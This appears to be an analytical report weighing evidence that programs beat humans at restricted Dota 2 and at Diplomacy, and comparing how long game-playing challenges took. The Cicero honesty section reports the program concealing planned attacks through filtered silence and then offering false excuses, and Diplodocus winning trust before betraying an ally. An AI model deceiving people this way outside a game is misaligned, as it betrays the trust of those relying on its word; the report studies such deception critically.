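The program was therefore almost certainly better than these teams on average under the rules they used. This is less certain for OG in particular, because only two of the twelve games were against OG. No team in this run played more than four games, so each had little time to find a weakness and learn to exploit it.

### Three days against the public

OpenAI Five Arena was designed to expose such weaknesses. From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could register and play against the program as often as they liked. It played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 of them, to 29 different teams. Its win rate was

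7,215 / 7,257 ≈ 99.4%.

This figure counts 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, sometimes immediately after choosing heroes. Most of these were probably losing positions, but Berner and colleagues acknowledge that a few players may have left for technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, the rate is

(7,215 − 3,140) / (7,257 − 3,140) = 4,075 / 4,117 ≈ 99.0%.

The correction raises the loss rate from 0.6% to 1.0%, which hardly changes the result. The opponents' strength matters more. Anyone with an internet connection could enter, so most teams were presumably far below professional level, and a program could win 99% of such games without being better than the best team.

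The few teams that won were much stronger than the average player. GamesBeat reports that the 115 people on winning teams had an average individual rating of 6,500, while OpenAI put the 95th percentile of players at about 5,000. The first team to win was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, which won in 45 minutes, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*.

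Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) also notes that one team won ten times. Luck can't explain this at the program's average loss rate. The most active player in the Arena spent nearly 30 hours on it, enough for about 90 games at three an hour, and a team with a 1% chance in each game would expect less than one win from 90 attempts. This team must have been exceptionally strong, found a weakness it could use repeatedly, or both. The program was thus much harder to exploit than its one-against-one predecessor, but some people could beat it more than once when they had time to practise.

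### How much the restrictions mattered

The small hero pool was the largest departure from the normal game. Seventeen heroes allow 6,188 teams of five, while 117 allow about 168 million. Professionals could not use what they knew about the missing heroes and how to combine them, and the program never had to learn to play as or against those heroes.

OpenAI's main reply is an experiment in which Berner and colleagues trained versions of the program with different numbers of heroes. They found that early training with 80 heroes ran at about 0.8 times the speed of training with 17. They suggest that a program with the larger pool could reach a similar level with roughly 20% more training, although a speed of 0.8 implies 25% more.

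The experiment can't support a firm conclusion about professional play. It covered only the early part of training, and the test games used only five heroes, which every version had practised. It therefore measured how much the extra heroes slowed the program in learning those five, but not how well it played the other 75.

OpenAI's attempt to add heroes to the real program is more informative and less encouraging. After The International, the team spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. With the new heroes, the program reached about the 95th percentile of human players and was still improving, but too slowly to reach a professional level before the OG match. OpenAI had not established the cause, but suggested that the network might be too small, the new heroes might need more training, or the larger pool might need a better way of choosing opponents. The company believed it could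 solve the problem, but it went into the match with 17 heroes.

In a smaller restriction, OpenAI removed three items and a power-up that let one player control several units at once, because supporting them would have required extra engineering. This ruled out some strategies for both sides.

Hand-written rules also determined which items the program bought, the order in which heroes improved their spells, which items they kept ready for use, and where the courier went. Berner and colleagues think the program would eventually have played better if it had learned these things. That is plausible, since a fixed shopping list can't respond to an opponent's plan. But the lists also meant that the program didn't have to learn what to buy, which is a substantial part of human skill at Dota 2. The match shows that a program that learned to play but bought items by hand-written rules could beat OG,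 which is a slightly narrower achievement than learning the whole game.

The program also received its information in a more convenient form than people do. At every step it read about 16,000 values directly from the game, including the exact health and position of every visible unit, which a person has to look up one by one. OpenAI says that the program saw nothing hidden from people, that the project aimed to study strategy rather than vision, and that drawing every frame of every training game would have taken many times more computing power. These are good reasons for the design, but they don't show that the advantage was small. Berner and colleagues observed that the final program was unusually good at judging when a badly wounded hero could risk an attack, and exact health figures probably helped with that.

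Reaction time was a more serious problem in the early versions. In June 2018 the program received information about an event an average of 1.5 frames after it happened and could respond one frame later. The total delay was 2.5 frames of 33 milliseconds each, or about 80 milliseconds, according to OpenAI's Greg Brockman, quoted in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). People take about 250 milliseconds to react to a simple visual signal in a laboratory, and probably longer during a game.

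OpenAI slowed the program's reaction time to about 200 milliseconds before the August matches. The version that beat OG took between 167 and 267 milliseconds to react, averaging 217. OpenAI said it had seen no change in the program's play after the slowdown, and credited its strength to teamwork rather than reflexes. William "Blitz" Lee, a commentator and former professional who had played against an earlier version, likened it to "five selfless players that know a good general strategy". The program still had some advantage in speed, since it never got tired or distracted, but faster reactions are unlikely to explain twelve straight wins.

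Berner and colleagues describe OpenAI Five's performance as superhuman. The evidence reasonably supports that description for the 17-hero game, despite the ten losses to one Arena team. It doesn't support that description for Dota 2 as professionals normally play it, because the only serious attempt to add more heroes fell short of professional level.

### Since 2019

After the OG match, OpenAI retired the program from competition except for the Arena. In May 2019, OpenAI began training a successor, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the rules. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the computation used for the original, and it beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. The method could therefore produce a much stronger player than the original program, which was probably held back by behavior left over from older versions of the game after months of surgery.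 But Rerun used the same restricted rules, and its published results are only against other programs.

As of October 2026, no published match appears to show a program beating a top professional team with every hero and item available. April 2019 can therefore serve as the end date only for the restricted game.

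## Evidence from anonymous league play: Cicero in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is the only one of the four games in which players need help from their rivals. In 2022 Meta entered its program Cicero in an online Diplomacy league without telling the other players, who took it for an ordinary opponent, as AlphaStar's ladder opponents had. Over 40 games, Cicero scored more than twice its opponents' average. Later researchers have questioned how much of this success came from negotiation and whether Cicero was as honest as Meta said.

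### Negotiation and support

The board is a map of Europe before the First World War, with 75 regions. Of these, 34 are supply centres, and each centre supports one army or fleet. The seven players (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey) start with three or four centres each, and a player who controls 18 centres wins outright.

When a game ended without an outright winner, as most do, Cicero's league gave each player a share of the points proportional to the square of their number of centres. If the seven players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the squares add up to 238. The leader scores 100/238, or 42%, and the player with five centres scores 25/238, or 11%.

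Players talk privately in pairs, then all submit orders for their units at the same time. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. Fleets can also carry armies across water.

All units are equally strong, so an Austrian army in Vienna cannot dislodge a Russian army from Bohemia on its own. If an Italian army in Tyrolia supports the attack, Austria has two units against one and takes the region. But Italy could break a promise of support and move its army against Austria instead.

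### Why self-play can fail among allies

Self-play's guarantee in two-player zero-sum games doesn't hold in Diplomacy, because a program may learn conventions that only its own copies follow.

Suppose two allies must each choose to attack in the north or the south, and the attack works only if they choose the same place. Copies of one program might settle on the south and succeed every time, but the program would then fail with human allies who expected to attack in the north. More self-play wouldn't reveal the problem, because the copies never go north.

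Bakhtin and colleagues, who built Cicero, cite earlier programs that completed tasks by talking to one another in language that people couldn't interpret. Even in Diplomacy without messages, a self-play algorithm that was superhuman at a two-player version did badly in games with several people. Self-play had worked in six-player poker, though, possibly because poker offers few chances to cooperate.

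A program trained to imitate human games plays in ways compatible with people's habits, but it can be easy to deceive. The *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describe an imitation model that, playing England, was 94% likely to send an army to Norway. After Russia thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had not agreed to do, the model became 85% likely to send it there. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement, and the model had learned the association without learning its cause.

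### Programs that played without messages

Researchers had written Diplomacy programs since the 1980s, but they first applied modern machine learning to the game in 2019, when Philip Paquette and colleagues trained a program to imitate moves from about 150,000 human games. It played no-press Diplomacy and was far stronger than the best hand-written program.

Later teams added search and reinforcement learning. In a 2020 paper, researchers at Facebook described their no-press program as human-level. In an experiment published the following year, several players said they had tried to identify the program so they could attack it, though they often couldn't tell it from a person. In Diplomacy, six opponents who dislike machines can gang up on one, which can't happen in a two-player game.

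Meta's Diplodocus followed in 2022. Like Cicero, it learned through self-play with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour, and the *Supplementary Materials* credit it with expert-level play. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection about surprising AI behaviour, the expert player Markus Zijlstra recalls several of its games. As Germany, usually a land power, it built fleets and left its border with France weak. Most French players saw no threat in a German navy and didn't attack. As Italy, it won Zijlstra's trust by repeatedly supporting his Austrian units for no tactical reason, then launched a crippling attack.

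Zijlstra, an expert player, adopted some of Diplodocus's ideas and says they helped him match its results for much of one tournament. His account suits the label "expert-level" better than "superhuman", which is how *AI Finds A Way* describes Meta's Diplomacy programs.

### How Cicero turned a plan into a message

Cicero combined a language model with a planner like the one in Diplodocus. The language model had 2.7 billion parameters and was already trained on internet text when Meta trained it further on 40,408 Diplomacy games containing nearly 13 million messages. It learned to predict each message from the earlier conversation, the board, recent orders and the sender's rating. During play, Meta set the rating to the highest of five levels so that the model would imitate stronger players.

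A model trained this way can write plausible messages, but they aren't based on a plan. Meta therefore labelled every training message with an "intent", meaning the orders the sender and recipient would most likely submit if they stopped talking at that point. The orders players actually submitted were unreliable labels because some players lied and others later changed their minds.

A separate model therefore predicted the orders from the conversation. Meta trained that model without the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive. It also added an artificial exchange after each message, in which both players confirmed that they had entered the agreed orders. On a test set of 194 messages, these steps and a better starting model raised the share of predictions that matched the message from 77% to 97%.

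The planner chose the orders. For each player, it looked for a strategy that maximised

expected score − λ × distance from human play,

where the distance measures how far the strategy's probabilities differ from those of the imitation model, and λ sets how much that difference matters. The result is

probability of an order ∝ human probability × e^(expected score / λ).

Suppose people choose one order 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, but the second is worth 5 percentage points more in expected score. The planner predicts the second order 29% of the time with λ = 0.1 and 97% of the time with λ = 0.01. Cicero used a range of λ values because some people play by habit and others calculate carefully. Each player's best orders depend on everyone else's, so the planner repeated the calculation many times before producing a prediction.

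Messages affected Cicero's planning by changing the probabilities it assigned to human players' moves. In one example, Cicero played France and offered to end a fight with England. When England agreed, the planner predicted an English retreat with 85% probability and pulled back its fleet. When England replied with hostility, it predicted an attack with about 90% probability and kept its armies on the coast. When England also asked Cicero to give up two exposed positions, the planner rejected that part of the deal because it would have left Cicero too vulnerable. Choosing moves by expected score therefore limited how far a message could mislead Cicero.

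Bakhtin and colleagues use an exchange with France to illustrate how Cicero turns a plan into a message. Cicero, playing England, suggests that both countries move into the English Channel so that they block each other. France refuses because its fleet in Brest has to guard the Mid-Atlantic against Italy. The planner then recalculates and selects two orders, London to the North Sea for England and Brest to the Mid-Atlantic for France. The language model uses these orders as its intent, so different orders would have produced a different message from the same conversation. Here it generates "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then."

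Cicero generated several candidate messages and filtered them. Sixteen classifiers checked for nonsense, such as a wrong place name or an impossible move, and together rejected 53% of candidates in the league games. Another filter removed messages that contradicted the intent. In a test it caught 65% of contradictions, but only 20 of the 1,013 test messages contained one. A third filter estimated how each message would affect the recipient's behaviour and dropped those that would hurt Cicero, for instance by warning a victim of an attack.

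To measure the effect of intents, two expert players rated unfiltered messages from three versions of the language model in 126 game situations.

| Information given to the model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Intents mainly helped messages fit the plan, raising the number that did from 105 to 117 out of 126. They improved accuracy about the board much less, which the model already received as input. The two experts who judged the messages were co-authors and had chosen the situations because they were interesting, but they didn't know which version of the model had produced each message.

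### The league result

Cicero played its 40 games between 19 August and 13 October 2022 in a "blitz" league on the website webDiplomacy, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. It sent 5,277 messages. The site told users that it took part in AI research, but nobody told Cicero's opponents that they were facing a program until the study was over, because Meta expected people to treat Cicero differently if they knew. After one game, a player said in a chat that they suspected Cicero was a program, but the others did not pursue the suspicion.

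Cicero's average score was 25.8%, and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. The second figure follows from the first, because the seven players' shares in a game add up to 100%. An equal share would be 14.3%.

Forty games is a small sample when scores vary this much. In simulated games, Cicero's score had a margin of ±1.7 points over 280 games. If that is a standard error and league scores varied as much, the standard error over 40 games would be about 4.5 points. Cicero's league score would then be roughly 2.5 standard errors above an equal share, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

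Cicero ranked tenth of 83 players by average score, but six of the nine above it had played only one game. Among the 46 players with more than one game, it came fourth, which puts it in the top 10%. Among the 19 with at least five games, it came second to a person who averaged 35.1% over 11 games, though that person's lead could easily be luck. The field was also uneven, with 14 opponents scoring zero.

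Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league. The ranking counted each player's best three games, which favoured those who played often, and only six of the 21 participants played five or more games.

The term "human-level" in the Cicero paper's title fits these results. They don't show that Cicero could beat the world's best players, since the league wasn't a championship and at least one regular had a higher average. They are also weak evidence about slower games. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* that players on other online schedules may have 24 to 72 hours for each round. Players in a hurry were probably less likely to notice Cicero's occasional contradictions, and its makers suggest longer negotiations as a harder test.

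### Games against players who knew

The league games also couldn't show how Cicero would do once people knew that a program was present. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this in 24 games with paid volunteers from Diplomacy forums. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn and guessed throughout the game which other players were programs.

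Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, which the study presents as strong evidence of superhuman strategy. But copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had the same chance. Twenty or more wins would happen by luck only about 1% of the time. Cicero was probably stronger than these volunteers, but by a smaller margin than the raw score suggests. People also faced several copies at once, and the copies may have cooperated more easily because they had the same habits.

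Cicero's advantage depended on the country. Playing Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centres, while people finished with 1.0. Playing Italy, Cicero averaged 4.1 and people 3.9. These comparisons are rough because some countries had few human players (England had only five).

People who were looking for the program became good at spotting it. Their guesses had an average F-score of 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end. The F-score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many copies they found with how often their accusations were right. Cicero therefore passed for human in the league partly because nobody was looking for a program.

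### How much came from talk

Wongkamjan and colleagues argue that Cicero won much more through tactics than through communication. They ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. Some sent ordinary messages, some sent only messages about game actions, and some sent random messages from old games. Even the best kind of message gained players only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained them 2.8.

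Copies of Cicero are poor stand-ins for people, however, and results in Meta's own simulations depended heavily on the opponent. Against six programs that imitated human players, Cicero scored 32.0% with messages and 13.7% without them. Diplodocus, which ignored all messages, scored 11.3%. These scores are weak evidence that talk was essential, because Cicero's score rose to 50.4% when it sent about four times as many messages, and removing the intents did no harm. The imitation programs had apparently learned that people who write a lot tend to be friends. Against copies of Cicero, the extra messages made little difference.

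Meta's records from the league are better evidence about people, and they show that negotiation improved Cicero's cooperation with them. The researchers compared the orders Cicero submitted with those it would have submitted before each round of talks. Talking raised the number of successfully coordinated support moves, in which one player helped another's unit advance as planned, from 2.1 to 2.6 per game. Human players averaged 3.5. The comparison doesn't show how many points the improvement was worth.

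Persuasion was also measured in the 2024 games. Before each round of talks, people entered the moves they planned to make. A message counted as persuasive if it suggested a move that wasn't in the recipient's plan and the recipient then made that move. The table compares the messages that people received from Cicero with those they received from each other.

| Measure | From Cicero | From people |
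|---|---|---|
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Messages flagged as broken commitments | 0.76% | 1.5% |

People were about twice as persuasive as Cicero. Some of that gap may be due to distrust, since players knew that a program was present and often identified it. Cicero's messages might have been more persuasive in the anonymous league.

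On balance, the evidence suggests that Cicero succeeded mainly through strong tactics, and that talk was a useful addition. Neither team appears to have run the most direct test, which would be to enter a silent Cicero in games where people could talk to one another. Cicero's makers also acknowledge that it modeled how a message would affect the current turn's orders, but not how it would affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

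### Whether Cicero was honest

Bakhtin and colleagues say they achieved human-level play by making Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the player it was addressing. They meant that its messages reflected the orders it planned at the time. But Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and it submitted the latest version. It could therefore make a promise it planned to keep, then break that promise a few minutes later without warning.

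The filters also let Cicero mislead people by keeping quiet. Zijlstra, who worked on Cicero, explains in *AI Finds A Way* that when Cicero planned to attack a partner, its language model wrote honest messages about the attack. The filter for harmful messages rejected them all, so the partner heard nothing.

After such a silence, Cicero would often open the next round with a false excuse, such as "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", and add that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra thinks the model picked this up from human players, who often write it after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't use it twice on the same person. Intents tied messages to current and future orders, so they didn't prevent false statements about the past.

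Other false statements were simple errors. In one test game, Cicero asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the move as if it had been Italy's idea. A player receiving such messages would have had trouble telling the mistake from a lie.

The 2024 study partly supports Meta. Cicero broke detectable commitments to people about half as often as people broke them to each other. But only about half of the messages the detector flagged were real cases, and it missed promises that didn't name a specific move, such as an agreement to form an alliance.

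Players nevertheless suspected lies from Cicero twice as often as from other people. Their suspicions are poor evidence of what it did, because they correctly identified only five lies in 2,276 messages from other people. By their own account, players also lied to Cicero more often than to one another, in about 5% of messages (273) compared with about 2% (45).

Cicero was thus fairly honest about its next move when it wrote its messages, and it apparently kept specific promises more often than people did. But it also hid hostile plans by staying silent and then gave a false reason for the silence, so "largely honest" is too generous. Both tactics are legal and common in Diplomacy, so they don't weaken the league result.

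### General-purpose language models

Cicero needed specialised training on tens of thousands of Diplomacy games. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could play the full game, including messages, without such training. Their software describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and prompts each model to negotiate and then submit orders.

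In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 did best. Between 6% and 14% of orders were invalid, a high rate for a game in which one missing support can make an attack fail.

Better instructions greatly improved play. Mistral-Small, another small model, at first told 59% of its units to stay where they were, which usually wastes a turn. More aggressive instructions cut this to 24%. Similar instructions raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from three games in ten to nine in ten. A low score in such a test may therefore partly reflect the instructions.

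Negotiation didn't always help the stronger player. o3 was clearly ahead of Kimi-K2 when they played without messages, but with messages its lead was too small to distinguish from luck. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory. This was less of a problem for Cicero because its planner gave only slight weight to keeping its orders consistent with its conversations.

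These scores can't be compared directly with Cicero's because France is the easiest country to play by Wongkamjan and colleagues' measurements, and six copies of a small model are probably much weaker opponents than league players. No contest published up to October 2026 appears to match a general-purpose model against Cicero or experienced people in the version of Diplomacy that allows messages.

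The other recent studies cover only parts of the game. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) includes a basic test in which models play without negotiation against countries that never move. *DipLLM* (2025) presents a language model with specialised training that averaged 23.0%, well above an equal share, against a set of programs that included Cicero. But those games allowed no messages, and all the programs, including Cicero, played without their usual search.

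Li and colleagues looked only at messages. They gave three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters 1,000 situations from human games and asked each to write the next reply. The models used a different mix of tactics from people, offering less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts. Further training on messages from successful players reduced the difference. The researchers didn't test whether this training would help the models win more games.

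A newer model, GPT-5.4, still had trouble on the board in *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026). Playing Austria, it typically finished with four supply centres, one more than it started with. Its best result was seven, but it came close to elimination in 27% of games. Cicero averaged 7.9 centres as Austria in the 2024 games with people. The comparison is loose because the opponents and conditions differed, but it gives no sign that general-purpose models had caught up with a specialised program from 2022.

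## Evidence from the historical record: how long each challenge lasted

Diplomacy has the latest end date of the four games, 2022, when Cicero played its league games. Calculating how long each challenge lasted also requires a start date, which is much harder to agree on. Depending on the start date chosen, the challenge of heads-up no-limit poker lasted less than two years or more than forty, and even for chess the figure can drop from 56 years to eight.

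### Chess and Go

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, presented his ideas on computer chess at a New York convention on 9 March 1949 and published them a year later in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950). He considered chess a good place to begin because its rules and goal are precise, it is neither trivial nor too difficult, people generally believe that playing it well takes thought, and its separate squares and moves suit a digital machine. He knew of one genuine predecessor, a device that Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built in 1914 to win with a king and rook against a lone king. It played only that ending, so 1950 is the natural start date for the whole game.

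Shannon calculated that perfect chess play would require examining about 10¹²⁰ variations, so he proposed a machine that played skilfully, perhaps as well as a good human player. A chess machine first earned the American title of master in the early 1980s, so his goal took a little over thirty years to reach. The more familiar figure of 47 years runs from his proposal to Deep Blue's win over the world champion, a much more ambitious goal than the one he set.

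Chess could also be dated from about 1957, when the first complete chess program appeared, or from 1970, when regular competition between programs began. The best programs in 1970 had ratings of roughly 1400, according to the chess publisher ChessBase. That is close to an average human player's rating. The engineers behind Deep Blue joined IBM in 1989, after about four years of work on earlier machines. If StarCraft II is dated from DeepMind's announcement, chess should for consistency be dated from 1985 or 1989, which means it took twelve or eight years.

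The end date is also debatable. *A short history of AI schooling humans at their own games* (Wagner, 2017) quotes Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the Chinook checkers project, as saying that Deep Blue played only exhibition games and never claimed the title. Chinook had to qualify for its championship match through tournaments. Schaeffer is defending his own program's place in history, but he is right about the format.

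A stricter end date is 2006, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated the program Rybka 1.2 at 2902. That was above both Kasparov's 2851 and the human record of 2882, which Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. The figures appear in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts. The comparison is loose because the association rates programs mainly on games against other programs.

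The starting date for Go is less certain. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* mentions a program from 1960 and a partly finished one from 1962, about which almost nothing is known. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a reasonable game of Go would be even harder to program than one of chess. Albert Zobrist probably wrote the first working program in 1968, and the Chessprogramming wiki lists his 1969 paper on it.

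Computer Go tournaments began in 1984. In 1987, the Ing Foundation of Taiwan started an annual tournament with a top prize of over a million US dollars for a program that could beat trainee professionals without a handicap. The foundation ended its sponsorship after the 2001 tournament with the top prize unclaimed. Programs had won only the prizes for games in which they started with a handicap of 11 or more extra stones on the board.

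AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol in March 2016. In January 2017 it won 60 fast online games in a row against top professionals, and later that year it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0. The British Go Association dates the Ke Jie match to March, but *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) correctly gives May. These victories all came within twenty months, so the choice of end date barely affects a duration of about half a century.

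### Poker

Bowling and colleagues note that researchers in artificial intelligence, operations research and psychology had worked on poker for over 40 years by the time Cepheus solved heads-up limit poker in January 2015. The earliest work, from before 1975, was thin. Nicolas Findler spent twenty years, on and off, on a five-card draw program meant to imitate human thinking, but later poker researchers thought he had simplified the problem so heavily that he could not learn much from it.

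The clearest declaration came in June 1998, when Billings, Papp and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced in *Poker as a Testbed for Machine Intelligence Research* that they were trying to build a program that could beat the best human players. They argued that poker demanded several things chess did not, including managing risk, bluffing, and working out an opponent's habits from unreliable evidence. Their program, Lokibot, played limit hold'em, and they had in mind the usual table of eight to ten people.

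Progress was slow at first. *The Challenge of Poker* (Billings, Davidson and colleagues, 2002) described a later program, Poki, as reasonably strong but well short of world class. The group then turned to the two-player game. In *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker* (2003), Billings, Burch and colleagues reduced the game from about 10¹⁸ states to models with about 10⁷, and computed near-optimal strategies for those models. In 2006 the new Annual Computer Poker Competition made heads-up limit its opening event, and dozens of research groups and hobbyists began working on it.

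Counting from June 1998, machines took ten years to beat professionals at limit poker (Polaris), almost seventeen to solve the game (Cepheus), and eighteen and a half to win at no-limit (Libratus). Counting from the earliest research adds at least 23 years to each figure, while counting from the 2006 competition reduces the Polaris figure to two years. The shortest duration is for no-limit poker, which took less than two years counted from the first big match. In Carnegie Mellon's public challenges, Claudico lost to professionals in 2015 and Libratus beat them in January 2017.

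The 1998 paper provides the best single start date because it states the goal of beating the best players and can be dated to a specific month. But the target changed along the way. The Alberta group set out to win at a full table with fixed bets, and no well-known victory matches that description. The closest is Pluribus, which came 21 years later and played at a six-player table with free bet sizes.

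### StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy

Michael Buro proposed real-time strategy games as a research problem in 2003. In 2010, programmers began holding regular competitions using the original StarCraft, released in 1998. DeepMind and Blizzard announced their StarCraft II project in November 2016 and released the software environment in August 2017.

AlphaStar first beat a professional in December 2018, 25 months after the project's announcement and 16 months after the release of the environment. DeepMind announced the win in January 2019, 17 months after the release. If the challenge ended with the Grandmaster result of October 2019, it lasted almost three years from the project's announcement, nine from the first competitions and sixteen from Buro's proposal.

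The longer StarCraft figures cover work on more than one game. Buro was writing about a whole genre, and the 2010 competitors wrote programs for a game that AlphaStar never played. The shorter figures count from 2016, although people had already been working on a very similar problem for over a decade. Sixteen years is the fairer number to compare with chess, because the 47 years counted from Shannon also include everyone's work on the problem, not only the eventual winner's.

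Dota 2 had almost no history as an AI challenge before OpenAI's project, which probably began in late 2016. OpenAI first showed a program in public in August 2017, and in June 2018 it announced its attempt to beat top professionals at the five-against-five game. The match against OG followed in April 2019, so the challenge lasted ten months if counted from the announcement, or about two and a half years if counted from the project's probable start.

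Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann were working on Diplomat, a program that negotiated in Diplomacy, in the late 1980s, and it was first described in about 1988. In the early 2000s, hobbyists created a shared system that let Diplomacy programs play one another. Learning research began in 2019, when researchers first trained a neural network on human games. Cicero played its league games about three years after that and about 34 years after Diplomat was first described.

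### The range for each game

The table combines these dates. The "stronger" end date marks the best result so far, even where that result falls short of beating the world's best players, and the "weaker" end date marks a result that establishes less. The last column gives a range of durations, the first measured from the latest start to the weaker end and the second from the earliest start to the stronger end.

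| Game | Earliest start | Latest start | Weaker end | Stronger end | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1950, Shannon's paper | 1989, IBM's project | 1997, Deep Blue's match | 2006, Rybka's rating | 8 to 56 years |
| Go | 1960, first reported program | About 2014, DeepMind's project | October 2015, Fan Hui | May 2017, Ke Jie | About 1 to 57 years |
| Heads-up limit poker | Before 1975 | 2006, annual competition | 2008, Polaris | January 2015, Cepheus | 2 to over 40 years |
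| Heads-up no-limit poker | Before 1975 | 2015, Claudico's match | December 2016, DeepStack | January 2017, Libratus | Under 2 to over 40 years |
| StarCraft II | 2003, Buro's proposal | August 2017, software environment | December 2018, private matches | October 2019, Grandmaster rank | 16 months to 16 years |
| Dota 2, restricted | Late 2016, OpenAI's project | June 2018, challenge to professionals | April 2019, OG | April 2019, OG | 10 months to about 2½ years |
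| Diplomacy | About 1988, Diplomat | 2019, first neural network | 2020, without messages | 2022, with messages | About 1 to 34 years |

These ranges are so wide that a careless or partisan choice of dates can support almost any conclusion. The longest figure for chess is 56 years and the shortest for StarCraft II is sixteen months, but the shortest figure for chess is half the longest for StarCraft II.

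The stronger end dates for StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy are also more generous than those for chess and Go, because no published match appears to show a fair win over the best players of the full game. If only such a win ends a challenge, all three were still running in October 2026, after about 23, 10 and 38 years respectively. Those figures aren't good measures of difficulty either, because DeepMind and OpenAI both ended their efforts in 2019, and nobody knows how long the remaining gap would have lasted if they had continued.

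### Measuring from beginner to champion

AI Impacts (2020) measures how long programs took to improve from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players. It estimates around 50 years for chess, over 30 each for Go and checkers, and about 20 for StarCraft. Because the period starts when a program reaches beginner level, a laboratory can't shorten it by announcing its project late.

This is better than counting from announcements, but the historical evidence behind it is patchy. The chess figure runs from 1957 to 2006. The start date comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which gives a 1957 program a beginner's rating of about 800 without naming a source. Another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, some seven years before the first complete chess program. AI Impacts acknowledges that neither graph is very reliable.

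For draughts, the count starts in 1956, when Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated a program on television. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) infers that the program played at beginner level or better, partly from a story that the demonstration raised IBM's share price by fifteen points. Counting to Chinook's title in 1994 gives 38 years, or at least 33 with a more cautious start date.

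The Go figure is a minimum because Grace could establish that programs had passed beginner level by 1987, but not when. Early programs rarely played rated games. The British Go Association says that Zobrist's 1968 program could just beat a beginner. If that is right, Go took 49 years on this measure, the same as chess, and the apparent gap between the two games comes from missing records.

Grace is more careful about where Go's clock stops. Three wins over Ke Jie could not prove that AlphaGo was the stronger player, so she uses a later version, which beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Rating systems such as Elo assume that the odds of winning multiply along a chain of players. If the May version had only an 11% chance in each game against Ke Jie, the later version's odds against him would be

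(89 / 11) × (11 / 89) = 1,

an even match. The May version's real chance was almost certainly higher, since a player with an 11% chance wins three games in a row only about once in 750 attempts. The later version was therefore probably stronger than the best human by October 2017.

The StarCraft estimate of about 21 years is the hardest to compare with the others. Korzekwa starts the period in 1998, when the original game came out, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. They thought that a program written at that time could have beaten a recent learner without using hidden information, which the game's built-in opponent relies on. He ends the period in 2018, when AlphaStar beat MaNa at StarCraft II. He claims only that this win showed a high professional level of play, although his table labels the period "beginner to superhuman".

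Chess would have taken much less time by that looser standard. Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, 31 years after the starting date that AI Impacts uses. That reduces the difference between chess and StarCraft from 28 years to about ten. StarCraft still took less time, but this was almost inevitable, because the count starts when a program reaches beginner level, which could not have happened before the game's release in 1998.

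### Why the later games seem to have fallen faster

Most of the variation in these durations comes from the start dates. Research on Go, poker, Diplomacy, real-time strategy games and Dota 2 has start dates spread over about half a century, from the 1960s to 2016, while the best-known victories in all five came between 2016 and 2022.

Suppose a method invented in 2015 leads to machine victory in two equally hard games in 2016. If researchers started work on one game in 1968 and the other in 2013, the first challenge lasted 48 years and the second lasted three. The real games may well differ in difficulty, but comparing durations can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of when research began.

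The age of the games also limits how long each challenge could have lasted. StarCraft II came out in 2010 and Dota 2 in 2013, so by 2019 neither challenge could have lasted more than about nine years, even if research had started on the day of release. Of the four games, only poker and Diplomacy are old enough to have lasted as long as chess. Counting from the first research program on each game, poker took over forty years and Diplomacy took about 34.

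Laboratories also choose which games to work on, and when. Shannon picked chess partly because it looked neither too easy nor too hard, and a company that wants a public success has an even stronger reason to pick a game it expects to win soon. An unpublicized failure leaves no victory date, so the comparison omits it. Both effects make recent challenges look shorter than a random sample of hard games would.

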